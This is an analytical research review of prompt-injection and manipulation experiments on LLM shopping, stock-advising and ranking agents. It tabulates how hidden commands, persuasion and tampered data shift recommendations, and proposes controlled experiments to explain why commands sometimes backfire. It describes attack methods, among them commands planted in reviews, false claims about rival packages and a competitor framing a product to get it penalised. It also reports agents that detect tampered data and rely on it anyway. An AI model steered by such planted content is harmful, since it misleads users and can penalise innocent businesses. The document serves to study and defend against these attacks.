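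A ceiling cannot explain the 2%, because if models already cooperate almost all the time, the rate has nearly 100 points to fall. But if the default is very firm, an equally strong push could still have little visible effect. Suppose, with invented defaults, that models cooperate 50% of the time in the competitive setting and that advice raises this to 84%, a log-odds shift of 1.66. An equal push in the other direction would lower a cooperation rate of 99.5% to about 97.4%, a change of only 2 points. The same push would lower a default of 90% to 63%, so a change of only 2 points from that default would be real resistance. Distinguishing these cases requires the cooperation rates without the advice.

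Some models do have defaults that firm. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models in a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Qwen cooperated in every round, with both fixed and changing partners, and Falcon and Gemma came close. Llama and Phi cooperated less consistently, so the same competitive advice could visibly change their choices but barely change Qwen's, even if it shifted the log-odds of cooperating equally in all three.

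## When injected content pushes the choice the wrong way

A command to recommend a product can make a language model less likely to recommend it. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) found this effect in a shopping task, using explicit commands of the kind a seller might hide in a web page. Some of the mirrored cues also backfired, but those were mild influences, mostly on moral choices.

### One altered review among 40 documents

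Paeng gave models 40 Korean-language reviews and product pages as search results and asked each model to recommend its top two wireless earbuds. The target was a product from Edifier, a brand so little known that GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended it in 100 trials each without the documents. Four of the documents were about the target, and Paeng altered one of them, a blog review.

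In one condition, Paeng inserted commands to recommend the target at three places in the review, which made it about 10% longer. Another condition used only persuasion, with an emotional story, signs that the product was new and an unfounded claim that it ranked first. A combined condition used both, tripled the review's length and gave it a sensational opening. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the target reached the top two. Each condition had 100 trials for GPT-4o-mini and Haiku, and 50 for Sonnet and Opus.

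| Model | No injection | Persuasion only | Commands only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 24 | 40 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 37 | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 66 | 8 | 0 |

Commands helped the target with GPT-4o-mini, made little difference with Haiku and hurt it with Sonnet and Opus. Persuasion raised the rate in all four models, although the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus could be due to chance. With Sonnet and Opus, the combined condition eliminated the benefit of persuasion. The extra length probably didn't cause this, because a replacement about three times as long, made from two other Edifier reviews, produced slightly higher rates than the original.

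Sonnet and Opus never refused to answer. They put other products in the top two, and Opus mostly chose well-known ones from Apple, Samsung and Sony, so a shopper would have seen nothing unusual.

### How much the unequal defaults explain

By default, Opus recommended the target in 54% of trials and Haiku in 14%, so Opus's rate could fall much further. The next table gives the effect of the commands in log-odds, with 0.5 added to each count. The intervals are approximate.

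| Model | Shift in points | Log-odds shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +23 | 1.16 | 0.51 to 1.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2 | −0.17 | −0.98 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18 | −1.31 | −2.46 to −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −46 | −2.49 | −3.61 to −1.38 |

The models' different defaults explain part of the gap between Opus and Sonnet. A shift in log-odds as large as Sonnet's would have lowered Opus from 54% to about 24%, a drop of 30 points compared with Sonnet's 18. The remaining difference in log-odds could easily be chance (p ≈ .15), and both models ended at 8%. Sonnet's shift is not reliably different from Haiku's either.

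Unequal defaults can't explain why GPT-4o-mini and Haiku differed, since they started only three points apart. The contrast was sharper in Paeng's tests of newer GPT models, which put the commands in a review three times as long. GPT-5.4 started at 24%, close to Sonnet's 26%, and rose to 82% while Sonnet fell to 4%. GPT-5 mini rose from 44% to 98%, while Opus fell from 54% to 14%.

Paeng attributes the backfire to safety training, specifically Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles. But Haiku also had this training, and its rate hardly changed. Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models, so the results can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Size alone poorly explains the gap between the two companies' models, because GPT-5.4 is not small and still followed the commands. But the companies' models differ in many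 ways besides their training method, and no experiment in the study varied the training of a single model.

### Ignoring a command, discarding a document or penalizing a product

If a model ignored only the commands and still used the rest of the review, the target's rate would stay at its default. If it discarded the whole review, the rate would match the rate with only the other three Edifier documents. A rate below that would suggest the model was reacting against the target.

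To measure the rate without the review, Paeng replaced it with a review of a Sennheiser product, which neither Sonnet nor Opus ever recommended.

| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 54% | 26% |
| Review removed | 28% | 8% |
| Review with commands | 8% | 8% |
| Review with everything combined | 0% | 2% |

Opus chose the target less often when the review contained commands than when the review was missing. Paeng bases this finding on the combined condition (0% against 28%, p < .001), but it also holds for the commands alone (8% against 28%, p ≈ .02). In log-odds, losing the review would account for −1.08 of Opus's shift of −2.49, leaving −1.41 for a further reaction.

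Sonnet's rate was 8% both with the commands and without the review, so Sonnet may simply have discarded the review. The combined condition adds little evidence, since 2% and 8% differ by only three trials. The injected content backfired on both models relative to their defaults, but only Opus's results are clear evidence of a penalty.

The other three Edifier documents were the same in every condition. Opus recommended the target in 28% of trials when it had only those three, but much less often when the fourth was included and contained commands. Paeng describes this as suppression spreading to the brand's unaltered documents. But all four documents concern the same earbuds, so Opus may have penalized the product named in the commands rather than the brand. Paeng also notes that the results would be the same if Opus were reacting to repeated keywords without making any judgment about trust.

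The injected content did not seem to make Opus discount the search results as a whole. When Paeng put it in an Apple document instead, Opus chose Edifier 46% of the time, which was not reliably different from its default of 54%.

Paeng repeated the combined condition with Apple and Samsung earbuds as the target. The table shows each target's rate before and after, in percent.

| Target | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
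|---|---|---|---|
| Edifier | 14 → 48 | 26 → 2 | 54 → 0 |
| Apple | 90 → 99 | 76 → 62 | 76 → 42 |
| Samsung | 69 → 93 | 28 → 40 | 34 → 20 |

For every brand, the change was most favorable to the target with Haiku and least favorable with Opus. Of the four results for Sonnet and Opus with the new brands, only Opus's drop for Apple was statistically significant (p = .001). Apple started higher than Edifier but lost less, even in log-odds (−1.44 against −4.77), so a higher starting point doesn't explain why Edifier fell most. Fewer unaltered documents supported Edifier, and the models may also have learned more about Apple in training. Paeng didn't test the commands alone or remove the altered document for these brands, so it is unclear whether Opus penalized Apple or only disregarded the altered review.

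### Does the model recognize manipulation and punish it?

Paeng attributes the backfire to the model classifying the commands as a safety violation and then trusting the whole brand less. This would fit the fact that persuasion alone did not backfire.

To see whether the models recognized the commands, Paeng required Sonnet and Opus to say whether they saw an injection before making a recommendation. They identified the injection in every trial, and in 96% of trials they wrote that they would disregard it and judge the target fairly. Yet Opus recommended the target in only 4% of trials, and Sonnet never did. Opus recommended it in 72% of trials with unaltered documents and a similar but not identical reasoning prompt.

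These results show that the two models can recognize the commands when asked to look for them, but not that recognition caused the drop in the ordinary trials, where the models returned only a ranking. Paeng didn't ask Haiku or the GPT models for verdicts. If GPT-5.4 recognized the same commands and followed them, recognition alone could not explain the drop. GPT-5.2 could recognize an influence and still follow it in the trials with mirrored cues.

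Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects:

| Added to the prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| Warning to ignore injected commands | 20% | 6% |
| List of criteria for judging earbuds | 36% | 22% |
| Both | 34% | 6% |
| Example of ignoring a command | 0% | 2% |

If a model penalized whatever it recognized, a warning that made the commands easier to recognize might have lowered the rate further. The warning didn't reliably lower it, but a rate of 8% could not fall much, and the warning also told the model to ignore the commands. The criteria, such as battery life and price, helped more. However, Paeng tested them only with the altered review, and Edifier's specifications were competitive, so the criteria may have favored the target without reducing the penalty.

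Models from other companies can also penalize manipulation, at least when a prompt tells them to. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) asked five models to rank ten Amazon listings, move manipulative ones down and name any that looked questionable. They tested 14 manipulative ways of rewriting a listing, from hidden commands to fake awards. The more often a model flagged a kind of rewrite, the less it tended to raise the product's rank, and many products dropped in the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attacks and were the hardest to manipulate.

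The flags may not have caused those losses, because the rewrites also changed how useful the listings were. With GPT-5, for example, listings full of superlatives fell by an average of 4.1 places. After an optimizer revised the rewriting instructions, the new listings used plainer, more factual prose and rose by 0.5 places, while the share flagged dropped from 100% to below 8%. The improvement could have come from fewer flags, better information, or both.

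*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that even an openly displayed "Sponsored" tag made shopping agents less likely to select a product. A model may have learned to treat promotion as a reason for doubt, without classifying the text as an attack.

### Stock advisers that follow tampered data

Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDrift* that agents can notice false data and still rely on it. They replayed ten investors' conversations with an AI adviser, each 23 turns long, on seven models. In every turn, the adviser could look up market data and news before recommending three to five stocks. Each conversation ran once with accurate data and once with tampered data. The tampering reversed the stocks' risk scores, altered other figures to match and added misleading headlines.

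Depending on the model, the advisers recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the investor in 65 to 93% of turns with tampered data, compared with 46 to 78% with accurate data. The rates were high even with accurate data partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 78% to 93%, a shift of about 1.2 in log-odds. A standard score of ranking quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

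Sonnet detected the reversed scores in about five of 230 turns but accepted the data anyway. In a later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, a check against a model's own knowledge flagged the tampering in 99 to 100% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable for the investors.

The evidence that a model registers the tampering internally comes only from Gemma 3 12B. Wu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare the effects of reversed and randomly shuffled risk scores. The two changed the activity in different directions (average cosine similarity was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction). This shows that the model represents the two inputs differently, but not that it represents one of them as manipulation. Two random shuffles might also differ, and comparing them would show how much of the difference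 is specific to tampering.

The claim that biased headlines alone can steer the adviser is also weaker than it looks. The headlines changed Sonnet's rankings by 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about as much as commercial models' rankings differed when sessions with accurate data were repeated (0.174 to 0.230).

In the earbud experiment, explicit commands to recommend the product made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose it less often, but persuasion without commands raised its rate of recommending the earbuds from 26% to 70%. In the stock experiment, false data shifted the same model's choices in the direction the data favored. This resembles the result for the newer Sonnet 5 in *SIREN*, where false claims worked far better than commands. The tasks may also matter, because an adviser that rejected the market data would have had little other information to use, while the earbud recommender had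 39 other documents. The commands also promoted a single product, which the model could rate lower, whereas the tampering affected the data on nearly every stock.

### How general the backfire is

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Paeng's study on newer Claude or GPT models. The study covers one kind of product in one language, and its trials ran between February and May. *SIREN* does include Sonnet 5, but most of the businesses it promoted were missing from the model's original list, so they could not have fallen lower.

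Many other studies couldn't have detected a backfire because of what they counted. Li and colleagues' benchmark of AI paper reviewers reports how often a hidden command raised a low score, but not how often it lowered one. GPT-5.4 raised only about 10% of its low scores across the three conferences, yet it strongly promoted Paeng's earbuds. A model's response to commands in one task is therefore a poor guide to its response in another.

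Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured whether an injected command moved applicants up or down when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked ten equally qualified people. A command to favor one applicant raised that person by an average of 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini and 4.1 with DeepSeek, so there was no sign of a backfire. The backfire Paeng found was in a different model family.

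The Wharton grading study is a closer comparison because it included Claude Opus 4.5. Its grades could have fallen, but planted commands hardly changed them. Opus 4.6 may respond differently from Opus 4.5, or the task may explain the contrast. A slight loss of trust might lower a grade by only a fraction of a point, but it can push a product out of the top two if the competition is close. In Wu and Lim's tests on Jev, telling the model to ignore earlier instructions weakened an attack, so a phrase can make an attack less effective without pushing the choice below its default.

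### When resisting an attack helps a rival

After the injected commands, Opus recommended the target 8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 40%, so Opus looks far more resistant by attack success rate. Yet Opus's rate fell 46 points from its default, while GPT-4o-mini's moved only 23. A test that counts only successful attacks would treat Opus's result as good because the attacker failed, even though the shopper lost a recommendation that Opus would often have made without the attack.

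The model may penalize a company that did nothing wrong. Paeng altered a blog review, which a customer, an overeager marketer or a competitor could have written. A competitor could plant commands that appear to promote a company's product so that the model penalizes that product. Paeng presents this only as a possibility, because the experiment gave the models a fixed set of documents. A real attacker would also need the search system to find the planted page and pass its commands to the model.

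Companies already try to influence AI recommendations with commands. Microsoft (2026) described links that open an AI assistant with a prepared prompt, which can store a lasting recommendation in the assistant's memory. According to Paeng, Microsoft counted 31 companies in 14 industries that had tried such methods. A model may treat these commands as the user's own wishes because they arrive through the user's prompt or the assistant's memory, so the earbud results don't show whether they would backfire.

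A rival can also harm a competitor without triggering any penalty. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had agents choose between two software packages. One package's description made a false statement about the other, such as that its developers had stopped maintaining it. The statement contained no command. In the main test, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 pairs. Across 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 51% of decisions, though the rate ranged from zero to almost 100% depending on the model. This method is simpler than planting commands in a competitor's reviews because the rival only has to edit its own listing.

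## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Four explanations of how a model's default affects its response to injected content are still plausible. The content may shift the log-odds equally at every default, with saturation hiding part of the effect. The model may discount content that opposes a strong preference, as in the strong version of prior dominance. It may overreact to opposing content, as Gemma did when another model's advice contradicted its answer. Or it may recognize the content as manipulation and penalize the option the content promotes. No experiment so far seems to have the controls needed to test all four explanations, but their predictions differ enough that a single experiment could distinguish them.

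### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts for content with a basic push of 1.5 in log-odds when the default is weak (60%) or strong (95%). Prior dominance multiplies a push against the default by 1 / (1 + |L₀|/2), as in the earlier example, while over-reaction doubles such a push. The penalty turns every push into a loss of 1.5 in the target's log-odds. Each cell gives the change in the target's log-odds, then the change in its choice rate in percentage points.

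| Account | With weak default | Against weak default | With strong default | Against strong default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push plus saturation | +1.50 / +27.1 | +1.50 / +34.9 | +1.50 / +3.8 | +1.50 / +14.1 |
| Strong prior dominance | +1.50 / +27.1 | +1.25 / +29.9 | +1.50 / +3.8 | +0.61 / +3.8 |
| Over-reaction to opposition | +1.50 / +27.1 | +3.00 / +53.1 | +1.50 / +3.8 | +3.00 / +46.4 |
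| Recognition and penalty | −1.50 / −34.9 | −1.50 / −27.1 | −1.50 / −14.1 | −1.50 / −3.8 |

The sizes are invented, but they illustrate why it is more useful to test a push against a strong default. Such a push separates all four accounts, while the first three all predict the same 3.8-point gain from a push toward a strong default.

Equal shifts in percentage points can mislead an experimenter into concluding that direction makes no difference. Under prior dominance, a push toward the 95% default and a push against it both move the rate by 3.8 points, even though the model has discounted the opposing content by more than half.

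If the model picks an option only 5% of the time by default, that share can fall by at most 5 percentage points, so a penalty is hard to see. A test for backfires should therefore promote an option that the model often picks by default.

### Setting the default within one choice

Firm and weak defaults on different questions are hard to compare, so the experimenter should vary how firm the default is within a single choice. Suppose a shopping agent chooses between two similar pairs of headphones, A and B. In a pilot, the experimenter varies only B's price to find five prices at which the agent picks B in about 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of trials. The main experiment then uses those five prices.

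Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, built a ladder of this kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B six versions of a security alert, with varying evidence that the activity was authorized. The model's probability of dismissing the alert ranged from 1% to 89%. They then put the model in groups of 12 agents and replaced some of the agents with attackers who always voted to dismiss. Because every attack pushed toward dismissal, the results can't be used to compare directions.

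The ladder also shows why an experimenter has to measure each default instead of assuming it. Two of the middle versions differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived late. The model dismissed the alert slightly more often when the record was missing, which makes little sense. This gap nearly vanished when the prompt listed dismissal first. When the agents could see one another's decisions, the order reversed and the gap was 28 points, even before any attack. A default measured in isolation may therefore not hold under the conditions of the attack. Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families gave saturated answers on the same ladder, so each model may need its own ladder.

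Shopping agents' choice rates may also saturate, since a small advantage in price or rating often decides their choice. The experimenter can reach intermediate rates by offsetting one advantage with another, such as a lower price with a lower rating.

Changing the price may also change how persuasive the injected content is. For example, a claim that B is good value may persuade less when B is expensive, whichever option the model chooses by default. The content should therefore concern something other than price, such as comfort. The experimenter should also repeat the series using ratings instead of prices to set the default.

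### The conditions at each price

The agent first chooses between products A and B with no injected content, in two separate samples. The experimenter then adds a sentence promoting A or the same sentence promoting B. Blandfort and colleagues used these three conditions (no injected content, promotion of A and promotion of B). Each product should appear first in half of the trials. The experimenter should also swap the two products' prices in half of them, so that a preference for one name isn't mistaken for an effect of which product the sentence promotes.

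Further trials add neutral text of the same length, because any extra text may change a choice. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five open models two contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces productivity. With nothing added, the models tried to follow both in 75 to 97% of cases, which left room for a shift either way. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, such as a claim of authority or a reminder of a past favor.

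Placeholder Latin in the same position also changed the models' behavior. The two Qwen models followed the second instruction in 42% of these cases. Meaningful phrases raised the rate by another 43 to 233%, depending on the model. Comparing the phrases only with no text would have overstated the effect of their meaning, because part of the change comes from inserting any words at all. The Qwen models sometimes used the Latin as a heading in their answers, so ordinary prose on an irrelevant subject is probably a better control than nonsense.

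A control without an attack can also change how well a defense appears to work. In another experiment, Magistrali and Shani let agents read either honest colleagues' explanations or random words of the same length, and continued each group both with and without attackers. The attackers, whose goal was to get alerts dismissed, raised the dismissal rate less in the groups that read explanations. But those groups dismissed more alerts even without attackers, and under attack they reached a sustained majority for dismissal about 39 rounds earlier than the groups that read random words.

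The experiment should test injected content at three or more strengths, such as one, two and four favorable reviews. The reviews should be worded differently, since repeated copies may add nothing. Each strength should have a control with neutral text of the same length.

Even the strongest dose should not push the rate to its limit, where further effects cannot be measured. Kumaran and colleagues had to limit one analysis to advisers with a stated accuracy of 50 to 70%, because advisers with a higher stated accuracy changed nearly every answer. Usman's matched feed experiment had a similar problem. Llama chose the remote-first option in all 50 runs after a balanced feed, so a feed favoring remote work could not raise the rate. The difference between the two one-sided feeds came entirely from the feed favoring office work, which moved 34 of the 50 decisions to hybrid work.

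The experiment uses five prices. Each price is tested with two samples without content, three neutral texts, and two directions at three strengths, which makes 11 conditions per price and 55 in total. With 400 trials per condition, the experiment needs 22,000 short decisions, far fewer than the 80,000 trials that Cherep and colleagues ran in their online shop.

### Reading the probabilities

If the model answers immediately and its token probabilities are available, the experimenter should record those probabilities as well as the choices. Magistrali and Shani added up the probabilities of the tokens that begin each action's name, then divided each sum by the total for both actions. Their software returned only the most probable tokens, and this method gives an action zero probability if none of its tokens are on that list. This is most likely when the default is strongest, which is also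 where the explanations differ most.

The size of a log-odds shift also depends on the temperature. Sampling at temperature T divides the differences between the model's scores by T, so a shift of 1.5 at temperature 1 becomes 2.14 at 0.7. Kumaran and colleagues divided Gemma's scores by 3.3 because the raw probabilities were overconfident. Dividing every score by the same number keeps equal shifts equal, so the directions of shifts within one model can still be compared. The sizes of shifts in different models can be compared only if the experimenter treats the models' scores in the same way.

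### An asymmetry can depend on the scale

If a model chooses its default option 95% of the time, an input that pushes toward that option has a target that starts at 95%, while an input that pushes against it has a target that starts at 5%. Whether the two pushes are equally strong depends on how one measures changes in probability.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in memory research. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, for example if an attack works better at some defaults than at others. Loftus showed that changing the scale, while keeping every score's rank, can remove or even reverse many interactions. Only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes, are safe from this. Knowing that the scale follows an S-shaped curve does not help unless one also knows the exact curve.

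In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use an everyday example to show that equal changes on one scale can be unequal on another. On a 100-kilometer trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only 14. They add that ceiling and floor effects are only one form of this problem, so keeping the default rates away from 0% and 100% doesn't solve it.

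Interactions in choice rates are especially likely to depend on the scale used to analyze them. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* includes yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales among the cases where changing the scale can make an interaction appear or disappear. *Interacting With Curves* reports that the standard test, which assumes linear effects, can find a nonexistent interaction up to 100% of the time in realistic situations. A test in percentage points could therefore find an asymmetry even when each push has a constant effect in log-odds.

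Bayes' rule and the way models compute probabilities both support measuring shifts in log-odds, but injected content may act in some other way, for example by drawing attention away from the rest of the page. The choice of scale affects the test of strong prior dominance, which predicts that a target with a lower default rate gains less and still ends up lower. Gains that are unequal in log-odds could be equal on a different scale.

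Other comparisons do not depend on the choice of scale. If a product is chosen less often when promoted than with neutral text, that is a decrease on any scale. Over-reaction also predicts that, when defaults are weak, a target that starts lower can end higher. In the prediction table, a target that starts at 40% ends at 93%, while one that starts at 60% ends at 87%.

The price and rating series offer another such test. Suppose the agent picks B 80% of the time in both series, because B is cheap in one and has good reviews in the other. If the same attack on B then leaves different choice rates in the two series, the result must depend on why the agent preferred B, not only on how often it picked B before the attack. This conclusion holds on any scale. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) presents a more general test of whether a change of scale could remove an interaction.

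### Noise in the baseline

The asymmetry between mirrored cues, L_B + L_A − 2L₀, subtracts the log-odds without content (L₀) twice, so any error in L₀ is doubled and changes sign. Suppose the model picks B 50% of the time by default, and each cue shifts the log-odds by exactly 1.5. In 50 trials without content, the model picks B 30 times (30 or more would occur by chance about one time in ten). The measured default is then 60%, or 0.41 in log-odds, so the cue toward B appears to shift the log-odds by only 1.09 and the cue toward A by 1.91. The model looks much easier to push away from its default than further toward it, even though it has no default preference and the two cues have equal effects.

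Across many items, this error produces a correlation between the measured default and the asymmetry. If every item had a true default of 50%, the content had no effect, and all three conditions had the same number of trials, the expected correlation would still be −2/√6, or about −0.82.

*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes the same error in medicine. In many trials, blood pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients with higher initial readings, but the pattern disappeared under an appropriate analysis. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* examines a similar problem in studies relating patients' recovery to their initial condition.

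One remedy is to take two separate samples without content, using the first to classify the default and the second to calculate the shifts, so that their chance errors are unrelated. But noise in the first sample still makes any real relationship look weaker, as Chiolero and colleagues point out. The headphone experiment avoids both biases because the experimenter can classify each condition by B's price, which has no sampling error.

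For data that already exist, Chiolero and colleagues recommend a correction by Blomqvist. It applies to the slope of a line that predicts the change from the measured baseline:

corrected slope = (measured slope + k) / (1 − k)

Here k is the share of variance in the measured baselines that comes from error. In the simulations, the correction recovered the true relationship only when k was known accurately.

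Baseline noise probably explains little of the negative correlation that Blandfort and colleagues found on BBQ, because they collected so many answers. Their repeated baselines differed by 1.7 points on average, which implies an error of about 1.5 points in each. An error that small would not produce a correlation of −.37 unless many defaults were close to 0% or 100%. Noise could explain more of such a correlation in studies with 20 or 50 trials per condition.

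### Corrections that cap the shift

Adding 0.5 to each count also limits the log-odds. With 50 trials, the highest possible value is ln(50.5/0.5), or 4.62. An option that the model picks in 49 of 50 trials by default has a value of 3.50. The measured shift from a push toward that option can therefore be at most 1.12, even if the true shift is 3, while the measured shift from a push against it can be as large as 8.11. Like baseline noise, this makes models look easier to push away from their defaults.

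More trials raise the cap. Fitting one logistic model to all the trials avoids correcting each condition separately, but it can't recover information that the choices don't contain, so default choice rates between 5% and 95% are safer than more extreme ones.

### How many trials

The number of trials needed in each of two conditions, for an 80% chance of detecting a log-odds shift δ at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

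n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [1 / (p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1 / (p₁(1 − p₁))] / δ²

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates before and after the shift. The table applies this to a shift of 1.5.

| Default | Trials per condition, push toward it | Trials per condition, push against it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37 | 37 |
| 80% | 92 | 36 |
| 95% | 380 | 96 |
| 99% | 1,900 | 440 |

Testing a strong default takes more trials because the model seldom chooses the other option. With 100 trials per condition and a 95% default, an experiment would detect a push against the default about 82% of the time, but an equal push toward it only about 30% of the time. Reporting only which push was significant would then suggest an asymmetry that doesn't exist.

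Comparing the sizes of two shifts takes more trials than detecting one. In the prediction table, prior dominance reduces the push against a 95% default from 1.5 to 0.61. Comparing that reduced push with the push toward the same default would take about 1,800 trials per condition. Comparing it with the same push at a 50% default is a better test of prior dominance and would take only about 430 trials per condition, because none of those conditions has a rate near 99%. If the experimenter calculates an asymmetry, the condition without content should get roughly twice as many trials as each of the others, since its error counts double.

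These figures treat the trials as independent choices about one pair of headphones. Thousands of trials would measure that choice precisely but reveal little about hotels or software tools. The experiment needs many product pairs, and its margins of error should reflect how much the results vary between pairs. When exact probabilities are available, testing more pairs is more useful than repeating the same prompt.

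### Margins, multiple tests and forecasts

A difference that isn't significant may be real but too small for the experiment to detect. To support the constant-push account, the experimenter has to state beforehand how large a difference would matter, much as Wu and Lim set a one-point minimum for a rise in Jev's probabilities. With a margin of 0.5 in log-odds, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two shifts has to lie entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. *Testing for Negligible Interaction* develops tests of this kind and finds that one that resamples the data performs best when the data are not normally distributed or their variances differ.

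If both shifts are exactly 1.5, an 80% chance of meeting this standard requires about 1,000 trials per condition when the default rate is 50%, and about 6,100 when it is 95%. Combining many product pairs makes these numbers feasible.

The definition of a "neutral default" should also include a margin, because a poorly measured default of 60% may not differ significantly from 50%. Blandfort and colleagues checked their results with a stricter rule that required the confidence interval for the default to lie between 45% and 55%. The share of neutral conditions with a significant asymmetry barely changed, from 44.4% to 43.7% on triage and from 39.3% to 36.8% on BBQ, although only 19 BBQ conditions met the rule.

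An experiment with 55 conditions allows hundreds of comparisons, and about one in 20 will be significant by chance if there are no real effects. The experimenter should choose one main comparison for each of the four accounts in advance and apply Holm's correction to these comparisons. For the remaining comparisons, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Blandfort and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

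A frozen protocol should also contain numerical forecasts. Before running their attacks, Magistrali and Shani predicted the honest agents' average dismissal probability with two, four and five attackers among the 12 agents, based only on how the agents behaved without attackers. The predictions were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%, and the results were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. All three predictions were well within the preset tolerance of 5 percentage points. But as they note, guessing 65% every time would also have passed, so the tolerance was too wide to show that the method had much predictive value.

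In the headphone experiment, the experimenter can estimate the push at the 50% default and then predict the rates at the other four prices. For a push of 1.5 against a 95% default, the target should reach 19% if the push is constant, 9% under prior dominance, 51% under over-reaction and 1% under a penalty. A tolerance of 3 points would separate all four explanations. A push toward that default would not separate the first three at any tolerance, because the predicted rate is 99% under each of them.

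### Interventions inside the model

Experimenters can set a model's default by changing its internal activity, without changing the product page. In their persona experiments, Bigelow and colleagues computed the steering vector as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. The matching answer was "yes" for half of their questions and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to say yes could not be mistaken for an effect of steering.

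A similar vector could make the agent prefer headphones B at an unchanged price. The experimenter would then add the same reviews at several steering strengths. Equal shifts in log-odds would support a constant push, while shifts that shrink as steering gets stronger would support prior dominance. The experimenter could also check whether activity along the context-reliance direction that Minder and colleagues found drops as the opposing preference gets stronger. A drop would be direct evidence of discounting.

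Steering can have side effects. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model toward sadness also changed how strongly it associated a story with anger. Steering toward a product might similarly change how much the agent relies on reviews in general. The experimenter should therefore also test unrelated choices, and compare the results with those from steering with a random vector of the same size.

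Internal interventions may also be the best way to test whether recognizing manipulation causes a penalty. The experimenter would look for activity that distinguishes obvious commands from honest statements promoting the same product, then suppress that activity while the agent reads a command. If the backfire disappears and the choices without injected content stay the same, recognition probably caused the backfire. This would be stronger evidence than asking the model whether it noticed the manipulation. Outside researchers can do this only in open models, and the clearest backfires have come from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the developers of those models would have to run the test.

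### Results that would refute each account

The **constant push plus saturation** explanation would fail if the same text, after subtracting the effect of neutral text, shifted the log-odds by clearly different amounts at different prices. An option the model already chooses 95% of the time can rise by at most five points, so a small rise there would not count against the explanation.

Strong **prior dominance** predicts that the same adversarial input will shift the log-odds less when the model's default is firmer. It would fail if the input shifted the log-odds as much against the 95% default as at 50%, to within a margin smaller than any meaningful reduction. The hypothesis doesn't include a rate at which the shift shrinks as defaults get firmer, so this result would rule out only reductions larger than the margin.

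The **over-reaction** account would fail if content pushing against the default shifted the log-odds no more than content pushing toward it. A weak default gives the best test because of the crossover. Experiments could also vary whether the content openly contradicts the agent's earlier answer, as the advice to Gemma did. If over-reaction appears only with open contradiction, it would not apply to most reviews or product descriptions, because their authors don't know what the agent has already concluded.

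The **recognition and penalty** explanation holds that the model penalizes a product and that recognizing the manipulation causes the penalty. There is no penalty if the model identifies the manipulation but still chooses a popular product at least as often as it would with the manipulated page removed. If the model chooses the product less often than that, but suppressing recognition makes no difference, the penalty has another cause, such as a reaction to repeated keywords.

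Experiments should test commands and factual claims separately, because Claude Sonnet 5 mostly ignored commands that promoted a business but often accepted false claims. A model's response to claims could fit a constant push while its response to commands fits a penalty, and an average over both might fit neither.
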